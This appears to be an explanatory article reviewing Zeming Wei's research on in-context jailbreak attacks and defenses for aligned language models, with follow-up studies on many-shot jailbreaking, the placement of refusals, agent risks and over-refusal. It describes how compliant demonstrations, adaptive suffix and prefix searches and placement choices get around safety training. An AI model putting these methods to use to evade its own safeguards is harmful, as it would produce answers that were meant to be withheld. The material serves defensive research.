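# Zeming Wei on in-context attacks and defenses for aligned language models

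## Zeming Wei, jailbreaks and learning from examples in the prompt

Zeming Wei (魏泽明) is a doctoral student at Peking University who studies how to attack and defend language models, the systems behind chatbots. In October 2023, while still an undergraduate, he and four co-authors showed that a few example conversations in a prompt can make a safety-trained model either more or less likely to answer harmful requests. Their paper had more than 200 citations by mid-2025, according to Wei's homepage.

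Wei entered Peking University in 2020 as an engineering student and moved to its School of Mathematical Sciences a year later. His early papers with Yisen Wang were about image classifiers, and he worked with Meng Sun on extracting simple rule-following machines from neural networks. From August to December 2023 he was a visiting student at UC Berkeley, where he was also a fellow of a student AI safety group. The October paper dates from that stay. From 2024 on, most of the titles in the CSAuthors bibliography *Zeming Wei* concern language models. He began his doctorate under Sun in 2025. *RAPO*, a February 2026 paper on reasoning models by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), lists his affiliations as Shanghai AI Laboratory and Peking University.

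### Safety training and jailbreaks

Developers first pretrain a language model on a vast body of writing to predict what text comes next. This teaches it to continue any text, including instructions they don't want it to give. They then train it further, on sample answers and on ratings of its own answers, to help with ordinary requests and refuse harmful ones. Here, an "aligned model" means one that has had this further training.

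The later stage makes refusal likely but doesn't reliably remove the underlying knowledge, and Wei and colleagues describe the alignment of current models as still "commonly superficial". A jailbreak is an input that gets an aligned model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. Some jailbreaks wrap the request in a role-play or a hypothetical, and others use wording found by automated search.

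The usual measure of the damage is the attack success rate, or ASR:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{harmful test requests that the model answers}}{\text{all harmful test requests}}$$

Researchers often use a second language model or a list of refusal phrases to decide which replies count as answers. In 2026, Wei and colleagues applied their training method to a reasoning model and tested it on WildJailbreak, a public collection of jailbreak prompts. The ASR was 68.7% before the training and 5.6% after it. An ASR depends on the requests and how they are disguised as well as on the model, so it means little without those details. In the same paper, a small model, Qwen-3-1.7B, had an ASR of 9% on the plainest requests in another test set and 58% on the most elaborate ones.

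### Learning from examples

Suppose a prompt contains three film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then a fourth review with nothing after it. A capable language model will nearly always add one of those two words, and usually the right one, even though the prompt never states the task. This is called in-context learning, and each review with its label is a demonstration, or shot. The model picks up the pattern from the examples without any change to its parameters (the numbers set during training), so what it learned doesn't carry over to a new conversation without the reviews.

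Wei's 2023 paper replaces the reviews with harmful requests and the labels with an assistant's replies. He calls the prompt an In-Context Attack if the replies comply and an In-Context Defense if they refuse. The defense appeals to people who run chatbots because they already control the text that comes before the user's message, and adding a few refusals there requires no training. But the defense might not hold against someone trying to get past it, a problem researchers had already run into with images.

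### Adversarial training and adaptive attacks

A change to each pixel that a person would hardly notice can make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Adversarial training is the standard remedy: during training, alter the images so as to make the model fail, and train it to get them right anyway. Written out, it is a contest between a trainer and an attacker:

$$\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max_{\|\delta_i\| \le \epsilon} \ell\big(f(\theta, x_i + \delta_i),\, y_i\big)$$

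Here $x_i$ is an image, $y_i$ its correct label, $\theta$ the model's parameters and $\ell$ the loss, a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The attacker picks the alteration $\delta_i$ that raises the loss most, within a limit $\epsilon$ on its size. The trainer then adjusts $\theta$ to lower the loss. In practice, the attacker takes a small step in the direction that increases the loss, trims the result back inside the limit, and repeats this a few times.

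The attacker in this formula always works on the current model. An attack of this kind, optimized against the model with its defense in place, is an adaptive attack. A test on old attacks can't replace it, because a defense that blocks a hundred known jailbreaks may have captured something general about harmful requests or only what those hundred have in common, and the score is the same either way. An attacker who knows about the defense will look for whatever it misses. If the defense consists of refusals in the prompt, the attacker will run the search with those refusals already there. The ASR from a fixed set of attacks is therefore a lower bound, sometimes a very loose one, on what a determined attacker can achieve.

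### Features that several classes share

Past a certain point in adversarial training, a model keeps getting better at resisting attacks on its training images but gets worse at resisting them on new images. Researchers call this robust overfitting. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, offer an explanation based on which features the model uses. Some features belong to only one class, such as a deer's antlers. Others are cross-class features, which several classes share, such as the wheels of automobiles and trucks.

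Their measure starts from the last layer of the classifier, which computes the score for a class as a weighted sum of features. Each term in the sum, feature times weight, is that feature's contribution to the score. For each attacked test image, Wei and his co-authors collect the contributions to the true class's score into a vector, then average the vectors within each class. They compare the averages for every pair of classes by cosine similarity, which is near 1 when two classes use the same features in the same proportions and near 0 when they share none. The sum of the positive similarities is the Class Attribution Similarity (CAS). With ten classes the sum has 90 entries, so a CAS of 25.6 corresponds to an average similarity of about 0.28.

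The main experiments train a standard network for 200 passes (epochs) over CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. The table lists CAS, then robust accuracy, the share of attacked test images that the model still classifies correctly. The limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change each color value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

| Stage of training | Attack limit 8/255 | Attack limit 12/255 | Attack limit 16/255 |
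|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch 10 | 16.7; 36.9% | 15.6; 29.8% | 14.4; 23.8% |
| Most robust checkpoint | 25.6; 47.8% | 18.9; 38.7% | 17.5; 31.3% |
| Last checkpoint | 9.0; 42.5% | 8.7; 34.1% | 8.4; 28.1% |

Use of shared features rises until robustness peaks, then falls well below its level at epoch 10. The proposed explanation is that early on, when the loss is large, features such as wheels help the model rule out classes like frog and bird. But wheels on an automobile also raise the score for "truck", and training with the usual label penalizes any support for "truck". Once the easy gains are gone, on this account, the easiest way to reduce the remaining loss is to stop relying on wheels and use something only automobiles have, while memorizing the training images. In one test image, the most robust checkpoint attended to the whole car, including the wheels. The last checkpoint attended only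 to the rounded roof, and the attack fooled it.

A small mathematical model makes the tension exact. It has three classes. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two, and every feature that is present has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier gives weight $w_1$ to the classes' own features and $w_2$ to the shared ones, with a penalty $\lambda$ on large weights. For $\epsilon$ below $\mu/2$, adversarial training then settles on

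$$w_1 = \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon}{\lambda}, \qquad w_2 = \max\left(0,\ \frac{\mu - 2\epsilon - \sigma/\sqrt{\pi}}{\lambda}\right)$$

The extra term $\sigma/\sqrt{\pi}$ appears because the loss compares the true class with its strongest rival, and whichever rival has drawn the larger shared feature benefits. With $\mu = 1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, the shared features drop out once $\epsilon$ passes about 0.36, while the classes' own features keep some weight up to 0.5. Training discards the shared features because the loss penalizes them, even though a second theorem shows that raising $w_2$ from zero up to $w_1$ always makes the true class more likely to beat a given rival under attack.

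The same account covers knowledge distillation, a known remedy in which a second model, the teacher, supplies softened labels. These labels can give an image of an automobile some credit for looking like a truck, so the model is penalized less for relying on wheels, which both classes share. Earlier work had used distillation to raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 41% to 48%, and in Wei's runs with distillation CAS hardly fell between the best checkpoint and the last. The fall in CAS also appears with other datasets and with a transformer, a different kind of network. It is sharpest in a one-step form of adversarial training that needs less computation but in which robustness can collapse suddenly. There, CAS dropped to 2.1 as robust accuracy fell to nearly zero.

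The pattern is consistent, but the evidence for the cause is mostly a correlation over training time. The schedule also cut the learning rate tenfold at epoch 100, and robustness peaked at epoch 108 in the run that the paper examines most closely, so more than one thing was changing. The theorems describe where training ends up for a given attack limit but don't describe when it gets there. Distillation is the closest thing to an intervention, and it changes a good deal besides the shared features. The signal also depends on how the measure is computed. When the researchers averaged over all pairs of images instead of averaging within classes first, every entry was near zero and the signal disappeared. They also acknowledge that many learned features are much harder to recognize than wheels. None of the experiments involves a language model, so the safest finding to carry over is the observation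 itself, that a defense can keep improving on the attacks it trains against while it gets worse on new inputs.

### The case for studying agents

Wei has also argued about where safety research should go. In an April 2025 position paper, *On the Research Priority of Trustworthiness Risks in LLM-based Agents*, Wei, Li and colleagues call research on agent-specific risks "urgent yet underexplored". ICML, a leading machine learning conference, lists the paper on its website under its later title, *Position: Agent-Specific Trustworthiness Risk as a Research Priority*. They define an agent as a language model (the "brain") combined with perception (retrieved documents, memory), action (tools, web browsing, sometimes a robot body) and interaction with people or other agents. They set aside risks that arise in the language model alone and sort the rest under truthfulness, safety, robustness, fairness,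 privacy and ethics.

Wei and colleagues' main reason is that every addition gives attackers another way in. A chatbot's attacker has to write to the chatbot, but an agent's attacker can plant text on a web page or in a public database for the agent to read. Attackers can also slip harmful demonstrations into a memory that several agents share, which Wei and colleagues compare to Wei's earlier attack using demonstrations in a single model's prompt. Safety training may also become less effective when a model is used as an agent. In a test they cite, called BrowserART, models that had learned to refuse no longer did so reliably when operating a web browser. They think filtering what the agent reads would help, but add that an adaptive attack can target the filter and the model together.

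They answer two objections. One is that work on the language model should come first, since a model that stayed safe in every environment would rarely act badly as an agent. They reply that nobody knows whether such a model is possible, and that work on the other parts is useful in the meantime. This seems right, though it supports doing both kinds of work more than ranking one above the other. The other objection is that agent risks already get enough attention, and their answer to it is the weakest part of the paper. Their evidence of neglect is a count of words in titles at ICLR 2025, another large conference. Across all subject areas, 181 titles contained "agent" and 724 contained "LLM", a ratio of 25.0%. In the area that covers alignment and safety, the counts were 17 and 133, a ratio of 12.8%. They add that only 11 of the 41 key papers in one survey of agent risks dealt with anything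 specific to agents.

At the conference-wide ratio, the safety area would have had about 33 agent papers instead of 17. The gap is real but small in absolute terms, and counting by title words misses any paper that studies agents under another name or in another subject area. More importantly, a count of papers can't show that a problem is urgent. The paper's attack demonstrations are better evidence for that half of the claim.

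The word "underexplored" no longer fits, at least for single agents. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI*, a survey from May 2026, maps risks and remedies onto each stage of an agent's work. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) updated its research agenda in July, partly because agents had become more capable and more widely deployed. *Workerville* (2026), an October study of agents in workplace settings, treats benchmarks for harmful tool calls and risky decisions as an established line of work. Researchers now point to gaps beyond single agents. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) locates them in open networks, where one agent's output becomes another's instruction or evidence. This is close to the infection risk Wei's paper described.

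Wei's only post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, contains only the link and abstract of the 2023 paper *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* by Wei, Wang and colleagues. In the abstract of the 2026 journal version, published in *IEEE Transactions on Pattern Analysis and Machine Intelligence*, Wei, Wang and colleagues go a little further and call the role of in-context learning in safety "pivotal yet understudied". Wei states no view on extinction risk or AI governance in the post, on his homepage or in the papers described here.

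## How examples shift a model, and why a few can suffice

### Building the two prompts

To set up an In-Context Defense (ICD), a developer takes a harmful request, perhaps from a public test set, and sends it to the aligned model without a jailbreak. The model refuses, and the developer saves the request and refusal as a pair. The developer then inserts one or two such pairs before every user's message, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation. The user's message then follows a conversation in which the assistant has already refused a harmful request.

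An In-Context Attack (ICA) has the same layout, but its examples show compliance instead of refusal. In both the attack and the defense, the examples can concern a different topic from the real request. Defenders need this because they can't know in advance what users will ask. It also helps attackers, who don't need to already have an answer like the one they want.

The defender has to decide how many examples to use, where to get them and where to put them. The experiments in *Jailbreak and Guard Aligned Language Models with Only Few In-Context Demonstrations* use one or two, and each extra one would lengthen every prompt, including the harmless ones. Refusals written by the protected model itself keep its usual wording, but the experiments use refusals written by Vicuna, an early open chatbot model. The examples go at the start of the prompt, so the attacker's text comes between them and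 the model's answer. Their position makes no difference in the paper's theory, but it has a large effect in later experiments.

### Two distributions in one model

It isn't obvious why two short examples should matter to a model that has been through extensive safety training. The paper's answer is that the model is already capable of both kinds of behavior, and examples change the balance between them. The theory treats the model's output as a mixture:

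$$P = \lambda P_H + (1-\lambda) P_S$$

Here $P_H$ and $P_S$ are distributions of conversations in which the assistant behaves harmfully and safely, respectively, and $\lambda$ is the weight on $P_H$ before any examples appear. In an aligned model, $\lambda$ is small. For this description to hold, the network only has to respond as if it were inferring from the text so far which kind of conversation it is in; it doesn't need a separate part for each distribution.

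The calculation rests on three assumptions. Requests are equally likely under both distributions, so a request on its own is no evidence either way:

$$P_H(x) = P_S(x)$$

Earlier examples don't affect how either distribution responds to the next request:

$$P_H(y \mid x_1, y_1, \dots, x_k, y_k, x) = P_H(y \mid x), \quad \text{and likewise for } P_S$$

Finally, the distributions differ on harmful requests by at least some amount $\Delta > 0$. If $y^{+}$ is a response that complies and $y^{-}$ one that refuses, then

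$$\ln\frac{P_H(y^{+} \mid x)}{P_S(y^{+} \mid x)} \ge \Delta, \qquad \ln\frac{P_S(y^{-} \mid x)}{P_H(y^{-} \mid x)} \ge \Delta$$

With $\Delta = 1$, a compliant response is at least 2.7 times as likely under the harmful distribution as under the safe one.

Now put $k$ compliant examples in the prompt. The probabilities of the requests cancel, because they are equal under both distributions. Since neither distribution changes as the examples go by, the probabilities of the responses simply multiply:

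$$\frac{P_H(\text{examples})}{P_S(\text{examples})} = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{P_H(y_i \mid x_i)}{P_S(y_i \mid x_i)} \ge e^{k\Delta}$$

By Bayes' rule, the odds after seeing the examples are the odds before, times this ratio. If $w_k$ is the weight on the harmful distribution after $k$ examples,

$$\frac{w_k}{1-w_k} \ge \frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}\, e^{k\Delta}$$

Each example multiplies the odds by at least $e^{\Delta}$, while safety training only sets the starting odds, so a few examples can be enough.

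To turn this into a number of examples, choose a tolerance $\varepsilon$. The weight remaining on the safe distribution is at most $e^{-k\Delta}/\lambda$. Requiring this to be no more than $\varepsilon/2$ brings the model's risk, meaning its chance of giving a harmful answer, within $\varepsilon$ of the risk under $P_H$ alone. (For a risk between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ itself would do, so the $\ln 2$ below is slack.) Solving for $k$ gives the number of compliant examples that is sure to be enough:

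$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

The same steps with refusing examples, aiming for the risk under $P_S$, give

$$k \ge \frac{1}{\Delta}\left(\ln 2 + \ln\frac{1}{1-\lambda} + \ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

With $\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the formulas give 7.6 and 3.006, so the bounds are 8 harmful examples and 4 safe ones. The table shows the harmful weight for this model, and for one that starts a hundred times safer, when each compliant example has exactly the minimum strength.

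| Compliant examples | Harmful weight, λ = 0.01 | Harmful weight, λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.002 |
| 5 | 0.60 | 0.015 |
| 7 | 0.92 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.996 | 0.69 |
| 12 | 0.999 | 0.94 |

For the safer model the bound is 13, only five more than before. The bound depends on the logarithm of $\lambda$, so making the model a hundred times safer adds only $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ to the number of examples an attacker needs when $\Delta = 1$. This is worrying if the theorem describes real models even roughly, because an attacker could overcome a large gain in safety with a few more examples.

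Wei, Wang and Li (2026) keep the theory in the journal version "to illustrate how minimal in-context demonstrations can efficiently alter safety alignment", as they write in the abstract. "Illustrate" seems about right, since the theory shows how a few examples could be enough, but not that real models work this way.

### A theorem about attacks more than defenses

The half of the theorem about refusing examples shows less than it appears to, because the model's risk is already within $\lambda$ of the risk under $P_S$ before any examples. In the worked example, the risk starts within 0.01 of the safe level, yet the bound calls for four refusals to get within 0.1. A stricter tolerance of 0.001 would require some refusals, but three would be enough according to the exact odds, while the bound gives eight.

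The defense is meant for harmful requests wrapped in a jailbreak, since an aligned model mostly refuses plain ones anyway. The theorem, however, doesn't include a jailbreak. One could account for this by supposing that a jailbreak raises the harmful weight to, say, 0.9. With $\Delta = 1$, three refusals would then bring it down to 0.31 and five to 0.06. But this assumes that refusing a plainly worded request is strong evidence about how to treat a disguised one, and a defender would need experiments to find out whether that is true.

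The mixture implies that a few refusals may do little against an attacker who also uses examples. If every example has the same strength, each compliant example cancels one refusal, so a defender who adds two refusals makes the attacker add only two more examples. That is very little in a long prompt, unless some examples count for much more than others.

### How quickly real models respond

Researchers have since measured how behavior changes with the number of examples, up to hundreds of them. Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, found that the average negative log-probability of a harmful response follows a power law. With $k$ examples it has the form

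$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response})\right] = C k^{-a} + L$$

where $C$ sets the starting height, $a$ the speed of learning and $L$ a floor. When $L$ is zero, each doubling of the number of examples divides the quantity by the same factor.

The mixture predicts little change at first and then a rapid shift to compliance, whereas a power law is much more gradual. Suppose the harmful distribution always complies and the safe one never does, and keep $\lambda = 0.01$ and $\Delta = 1$. The negative log-probability of compliance is then 3.62 after one example, 2.67 after two, 1.03 after four and 0.03 after eight. Successive doublings of the number of examples divide it by about 1.4, then 2.6, then 32, and the next would divide it by nearly 3,000.

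Averaging over requests might explain part of the mismatch, since a mix of exponential curves with different rates can look like a power law over a limited range. But the theorem still rules out a true power law, because its $\Delta$ is a minimum separation that holds for every harmful request. If every curve falls at least as fast as that minimum implies, so does their average. A true power law would require some requests to have a separation arbitrarily close to zero.

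The bound also fits poorly with the number of examples needed in practice. On one set of tasks, Anil and colleagues found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 and 256 worked consistently. For the bound to equal 256 with $\lambda = 0.01$, $\Delta$ would have to be about 0.03. A compliant answer would then be only 3% more likely from a harmful assistant than from a safe one, which is hard to reconcile with the two being clearly different kinds of assistant. With $\Delta = 1$, $\lambda$ would have to be around $10^{-110}$, which is implausibly small for a language model.

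Topic also matters more than the theorem implies. Anil and colleagues found that examples from one narrow category of harm had no effect on requests from another. Examples from many categories, excluding the request's own, worked as well as matching ones. This qualifies the claim that examples needn't match the request. Narrow examples may support a third hypothesis, that the assistant complies on one subject only. A mixture of two distributions doesn't include that possibility.

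The general Bayesian idea has more support than Wei's version of it. In *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (2024), Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues fitted a related mixture model to seven instruction-tuned models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They added a coefficient that lets one example count as more or less than one update. Their law's average error was 0.163, against 0.168 for a power law and 0.160 for a logistic curve, and most differences weren't statistically significant. In small models trained on artificial data, their law best predicted the rest of a curve from its first 5%. They don't conclude that language models are Bayesian learners, because curves with no Bayesian basis fit equally well.

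They also compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests and behave like an assistant. The fitted starting weight on unsafe behavior went down, but enough examples still brought the behavior back. Similarly, Anil and colleagues found that safety training shifted the power-law curve without reducing its exponent, so attackers needed more examples but the model learned from them as fast as before. In Wei's terms, training lowered $\lambda$ and left $\Delta$ roughly unchanged, which is the part of the theory with the best independent support.

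How much a lower $\lambda$ buys depends on the curve, however. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, propose that the log-odds grow with a power of the number of examples below 1:

$$\ln\frac{w_k}{1-w_k} = \ln\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda} + \gamma k^{1-\alpha}$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ and $\gamma = \Delta$ recovers Wei's version. For positive $\alpha$, each example adds less than the one before. The researchers tested this on yes/no questions about traits such as psychopathy and narcissism, with up to 128 examples. On Llama 3.1 8B, predictions for conditions left out of the fit correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. Answering "yes" to an unpleasant statement is much simpler than writing a harmful answer, so the equation may not carry over in detail to the latter.

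If it does carry over, safety training looks more useful. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 1$, chosen purely for illustration, the harmful weight reaches one half after about 21 examples when $\lambda = 0.01$ and about 85 when $\lambda = 0.0001$. This reduction in $\lambda$ multiplies the number of examples by about four, whereas under Wei's version it adds about five examples.

One would expect this slowdown if earlier examples do affect the two distributions. For example, if the safe assistant becomes a little more likely to comply after a long run of compliance, another compliant example is weaker evidence that the assistant was harmful all along, and the odds grow by less than $e^{\Delta}$.

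### Harmless examples, order and training stage

In *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?*, Dai and Patel (2026) tested the assumptions more directly. They mixed examples of an assistant helping with harmless requests with examples of an assistant helping with harmful ones. No example contained a refusal, so this isn't a test of ICD. They asked what a model learns from seeing an assistant comply. It might learn to comply with anything, in which case both kinds of example should have the same effect. It might respond only to the harmful examples, or the harmless ones might have some effect of their own.

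They ran 1,404 harmful requests through four models, each with two random draws of examples, and had a classifier judge whether the model refused. The total number of examples went up to 128. They then modeled the log-odds of compliance as a weighted sum of $\ln(N_h+1)$ and $\ln(N_b+1)$, where $N_h$ is the number of harmful examples and $N_b$ the number of harmless ones. The table gives the weight on the harmless examples. A negative weight means the harmless examples made the model less likely to comply with the harmful request at the end.

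| Model | Compliance with no examples | Weight on harmless examples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.8% | −0.178 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 22.4% | −0.201 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 15.7% | −0.012 (not significant) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 10.3% | +0.032 |

Going from zero to 31 harmless examples would roughly halve Gemma's odds of compliance. In Llama, the effect outweighed the attack. With 16 harmful and 48 harmless examples, Llama complied about ten percentage points less often than with no examples. The general pattern held when Dai and Patel used harmless requests that sounded dangerous, or harmful requests rewritten into harmless ones with the same sentence structure, so differences in subject or length can't explain it.

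Under the simplest interpretation of the mixture, a harmless example should have no effect, because the request is equally likely under both distributions and both would presumably answer it helpfully. The OLMo results fit this interpretation. The results for Llama and Gemma suggest that harmless requests are evidence of a safe conversation, contrary to the assumption that requests carry no information. Another possibility is that this assumption holds but the harmful assistant answers harmless questions differently. Either explanation adds another assumption to the theory, and that assumption has to vary by model to account for the GPT-OSS results.

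The GPT-OSS results also fit the separation assumption poorly. The model's compliance stayed low no matter how many examples were in the prompt. If each harmful example multiplied the odds by a fixed factor above 1, more than a hundred of them should have had a large effect unless that factor was very close to 1.

The order of the examples is the clearest problem for the theory. If earlier examples don't affect either distribution, the odds are a product of separate factors, so order shouldn't matter. Dai and Patel rearranged the same mix of 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples. Except in GPT-OSS, compliance was highest when the harmful ones came last, just before the real request. It was lowest when they came at the beginning or in the middle. Putting the harmful examples last rather than first raised compliance by 35 percentage points for Gemma, about 19 for Llama and 13 for OLMo.

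A smaller experiment also contradicts the same assumption. When the replies in the examples all began with "Answer:", Llama began 86.9% of its refusals with that word, so the examples changed how it refused. Gemma almost never copied an opening phrase when it refused.

The stage of training also mattered. Dai and Patel compared versions of OLMo that its developers had published from several points in training. In the version fine-tuned only on sample answers, harmless examples made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests (a weight of +0.092). The effect disappeared after preference optimization, which trains a model to favor better answers over worse ones, and did not return after a later stage of reinforcement learning. These results come from a single family of models, but they suggest that training can change what a model infers from examples as well as its starting odds.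 The theorem represents safety training only through $\lambda$ and $\Delta$, so it cannot represent such a change.

### Where the refusals go, and what surrounds them

If the latest examples have the most influence, putting the refusals first looks like a poor choice. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with a single fixed refusal against 32 compliant examples. The attack success rate was 63.5% with no defense, 58.0% with the refusal at the start, 42.5% with it in the middle and 4.2% with it at the end. Under the equal-strength mixture, one refusal among so many compliant examples should have little effect in any position. However, the end position differs in more than distance, because a refusal there comes after the user's real request.

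Chen and colleagues explain their result by treating examples as a kind of temporary training. In two models, they found that the internal representation of a harmful request moved steadily away from the region associated with refusal as the number of compliant examples rose from 1 to 16. They argue that a final refusal pushes it back. The measured drift is evidence that the effect accumulates, but the explanation has gaps. These models process each word using only the words before it, so a refusal placed after the request can't change the representation of the request itself, only what the model computes next. The formula for the drift also averages over examples instead of adding them up, so more examples of the same kind wouldn't by themselves produce a larger push.

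Examples of refusals also don't always make a model safer. In *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) added three refusing examples to two kinds of system prompt, the developer's standing instructions to a model. One gave the model the role of a safe and harmless assistant, and the other gave it the task of responding safely. Across four models without a reasoning mode, the examples changed the share of safe responses to jailbroken requests by between −1.9 and +4.5 percentage points with the role prompt, and by between −13.6 and +0.1 with the task prompt. When Qwen3-8B wrote out its reasoning first, the examples lowered that share with both prompts, by 13.2 and 15.9 points.

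In Wei's mixture, a refusing example can only increase the weight on the safe distribution. Wang and colleagues didn't test refusals without a system prompt, so their results don't directly contradict ICD in its original form, but many deployed chatbots have a system prompt. Wang and colleagues suggest that examples draw attention away from a task instruction but reinforce a role. It is unclear why examples would have these opposite effects, since the task and role prompts appear in the same place and both tell the model to refuse harmful requests.

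## Testing the defense

### Results on models from 2023

Wei and his co-authors tested ICD on four models that their developers have since replaced. Three were open models with about 7 billion parameters each (Vicuna, Llama-2 and Qwen), and the fourth was the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The harmful requests came from AdvBench, a public list of about 500. The researchers judged whether an attack had worked by searching each reply for refusal phrases such as "I cannot" and running a classifier trained to detect harmful answers. A person settled the cases where the two disagreed. By this measure, 20 harmful examples in the prompt raised GPT-4's ASR from 0% to 81%.

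For the defense, they used only one or two refusals and tried four kinds of attack. In the simplest, the attacker adds a suffix that an automated search has produced on other models. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request up to 20 times based on the target's replies. The other two attacks are adaptive searches, GCG for a suffix and AutoDAN for a prefix. Both need the model's internal probabilities, so the researchers couldn't run them on GPT-4. The table gives the ASR with no defense, then with two refusals.

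| Model | Transferred suffix | PAIR | GCG (adaptive) | AutoDAN (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 60% → 4% | 59% → 48% | 95% → 75% | 91% → 81% |
| Llama-2 | 21% → 0% | 26% → 2% | 38% → 20% | 54% → 27% |
| Qwen | 35% → 21% | 43% → 12% | 63% → 24% | 55% → 23% |
| GPT-4 | 1% → 0% | 20% → 2% | – | – |

The first two columns differ most for Vicuna, where two refusals almost completely stopped the transferred suffix from working but did little against PAIR. One possible reason is that the search produced the suffix without any refusals in the prompt, so any extra text might have disrupted it. This can't fully explain the difference, because adding a safety reminder to the system message lowered the suffix's success rate only to 39%. Another possible reason is that a PAIR request no longer looks much like the plainly worded requests in the examples. The researchers didn't try harmless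 examples as a control, which would have helped to distinguish between these explanations.

The adaptive results matter most to a defender. Averaged over the three open models, two refusals lowered the ASR from 65% to 40% for GCG and from 67% to 44% for AutoDAN. This is better than the safety reminder, which left GCG at 55%, but a defense that fails 40% of the time offers little protection. The searches also ran for only 100 steps, and longer ones might have found more successful attacks.

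These figures come from the preprint. The abstract of the 2026 journal version contains no numbers, but in it Wei and colleagues write of "robust safeguards for real-world deployment". This is a stronger claim than they made in the preprint's abstract, and it is hard to reconcile with the preprint's adaptive results.

The researchers also combined the two kinds of example in the same prompt on Vicuna, placing the refusals before the harmful examples. Ten harmful examples alone gave an ASR of 87%. One refusal lowered it to 59%, and two lowered it to 56%. With five harmful examples, two refusals lowered the ASR from 45% to 36%. In the equal-strength version of the theorem, two refusals would cancel two harmful examples. Interpolation between the undefended results suggests that they canceled about one of the five and nearly four of the ten. Equal strength is therefore a reasonable first guess,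 except that the second refusal added very little to the effect of the first.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

One weakness of the experiments is that the researchers took the refused requests in their examples from AdvBench, the same list they used for testing. Any direct overlap would barely change the average, since it would involve only one or two requests out of 500. But the examples share the style and range of topics of the test requests, and real users' requests may not. The researchers also tested their attack on a second collection, HarmBench, but they didn't test ICD on it because it had no ready-made way to run defenses.

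In these tests, the defense added little computing time and did little harm to general performance. Adding two refusals to the prompt increased computing time by about 2% for Vicuna and less than 1% for GPT-4. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, Vicuna's score went from 70.3 to 69.8 and GPT-4's from 88.1 to 89.4. On MT-bench, which grades open-ended answers out of 10, Vicuna's score went from 6.68 to 6.59 and GPT-4's from 8.89 to 9.24.

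But these tests contain few harmless questions that an overcautious model would refuse. The likely drawback of showing a model refusals is over-refusal, where it turns down harmless requests because they resemble harmful ones. XSTest measures this with questions such as how to kill a computer process. *Defending Jailbreak Prompts via In-Context Adversarial Game* (2024) reports XSTest results for several defenses. ICD raised the over-refusal rate from 32.5% to 34.0% on GPT-3.5 and from 37.0% to 44.0% on Vicuna. The safety reminder raised it more, to 37.0% and 54.5%.

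So ICD increased over-refusal, a side effect that the original tests missed, though the increase was smaller than with the obvious alternative. Vicuna had the worst tradeoff, since its over-refusal rose by 7 points in this test, while its ASR under PAIR fell by only 11 points in Wei's experiments.

### Longer attacks and newer models

The open models Wei tested could read only about 4,000 tokens (word fragments) at a time, so ten harmful examples came close to the limit. Anil and colleagues' many-shot study used models that could read far more. In that study, an attack with 205 harmful examples succeeded on 61% of requests involving deception. ICD lowered the success rate only to 54%, while a warning text lowered it to 2%. Shorter attacks gave a similar pattern.

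We can't conclude from this that instructions work better than examples, because the warning appeared both before and after the attacker's text, while the refusals appeared only before it. Position alone can make a large difference. The researchers also didn't measure how the warning affected ordinary use. In Anthropic's post about the study, Anil and colleagues wrote that they were still examining the trade-offs of such defenses.

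In another experiment, less directly relevant to ICD, they fine-tuned a model to respond harmlessly to prompts containing up to ten harmful examples. After enough of this training, adding examples of good behavior to the prompt no longer made good behavior more likely. The model had apparently already learned from training what the examples would have taught it. If this holds more widely, ICD will help least with models already trained on such prompts. Those models may still need some other protection, because the training did not stop the model from learning harmful behavior from long prompts.

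Chen and colleagues, who studied refusal position, also retested ICD on newer models, using ten refusals instead of two. Two of their four attacks filled the prompt with harmful examples, and the other two led the model toward a harmful answer over several turns of conversation. ICD lowered the average ASR across the four attacks and two sets of requests from 76.7% to 66.5% on Llama 3.1 8B and from 45.2% to 38.6% on Qwen2.5 7B. It made almost no difference on two commercial models, lowering the average from 46.6% to 45.7% on GPT-4o and from 40.0% to 38.7% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. One of the conversational attacks worked on every AdvBench request to GPT-4o without a defense and on 99% with ICD.

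Wang and colleagues report in their abstract that adding examples to a system prompt did up to 21.2 percentage points of damage. The examples behind that figure were three harmless exchanges, one of them about the capital of France, added to a task-style system prompt on Qwen-7B-Chat. Examples of refusals did less damage to the same model.

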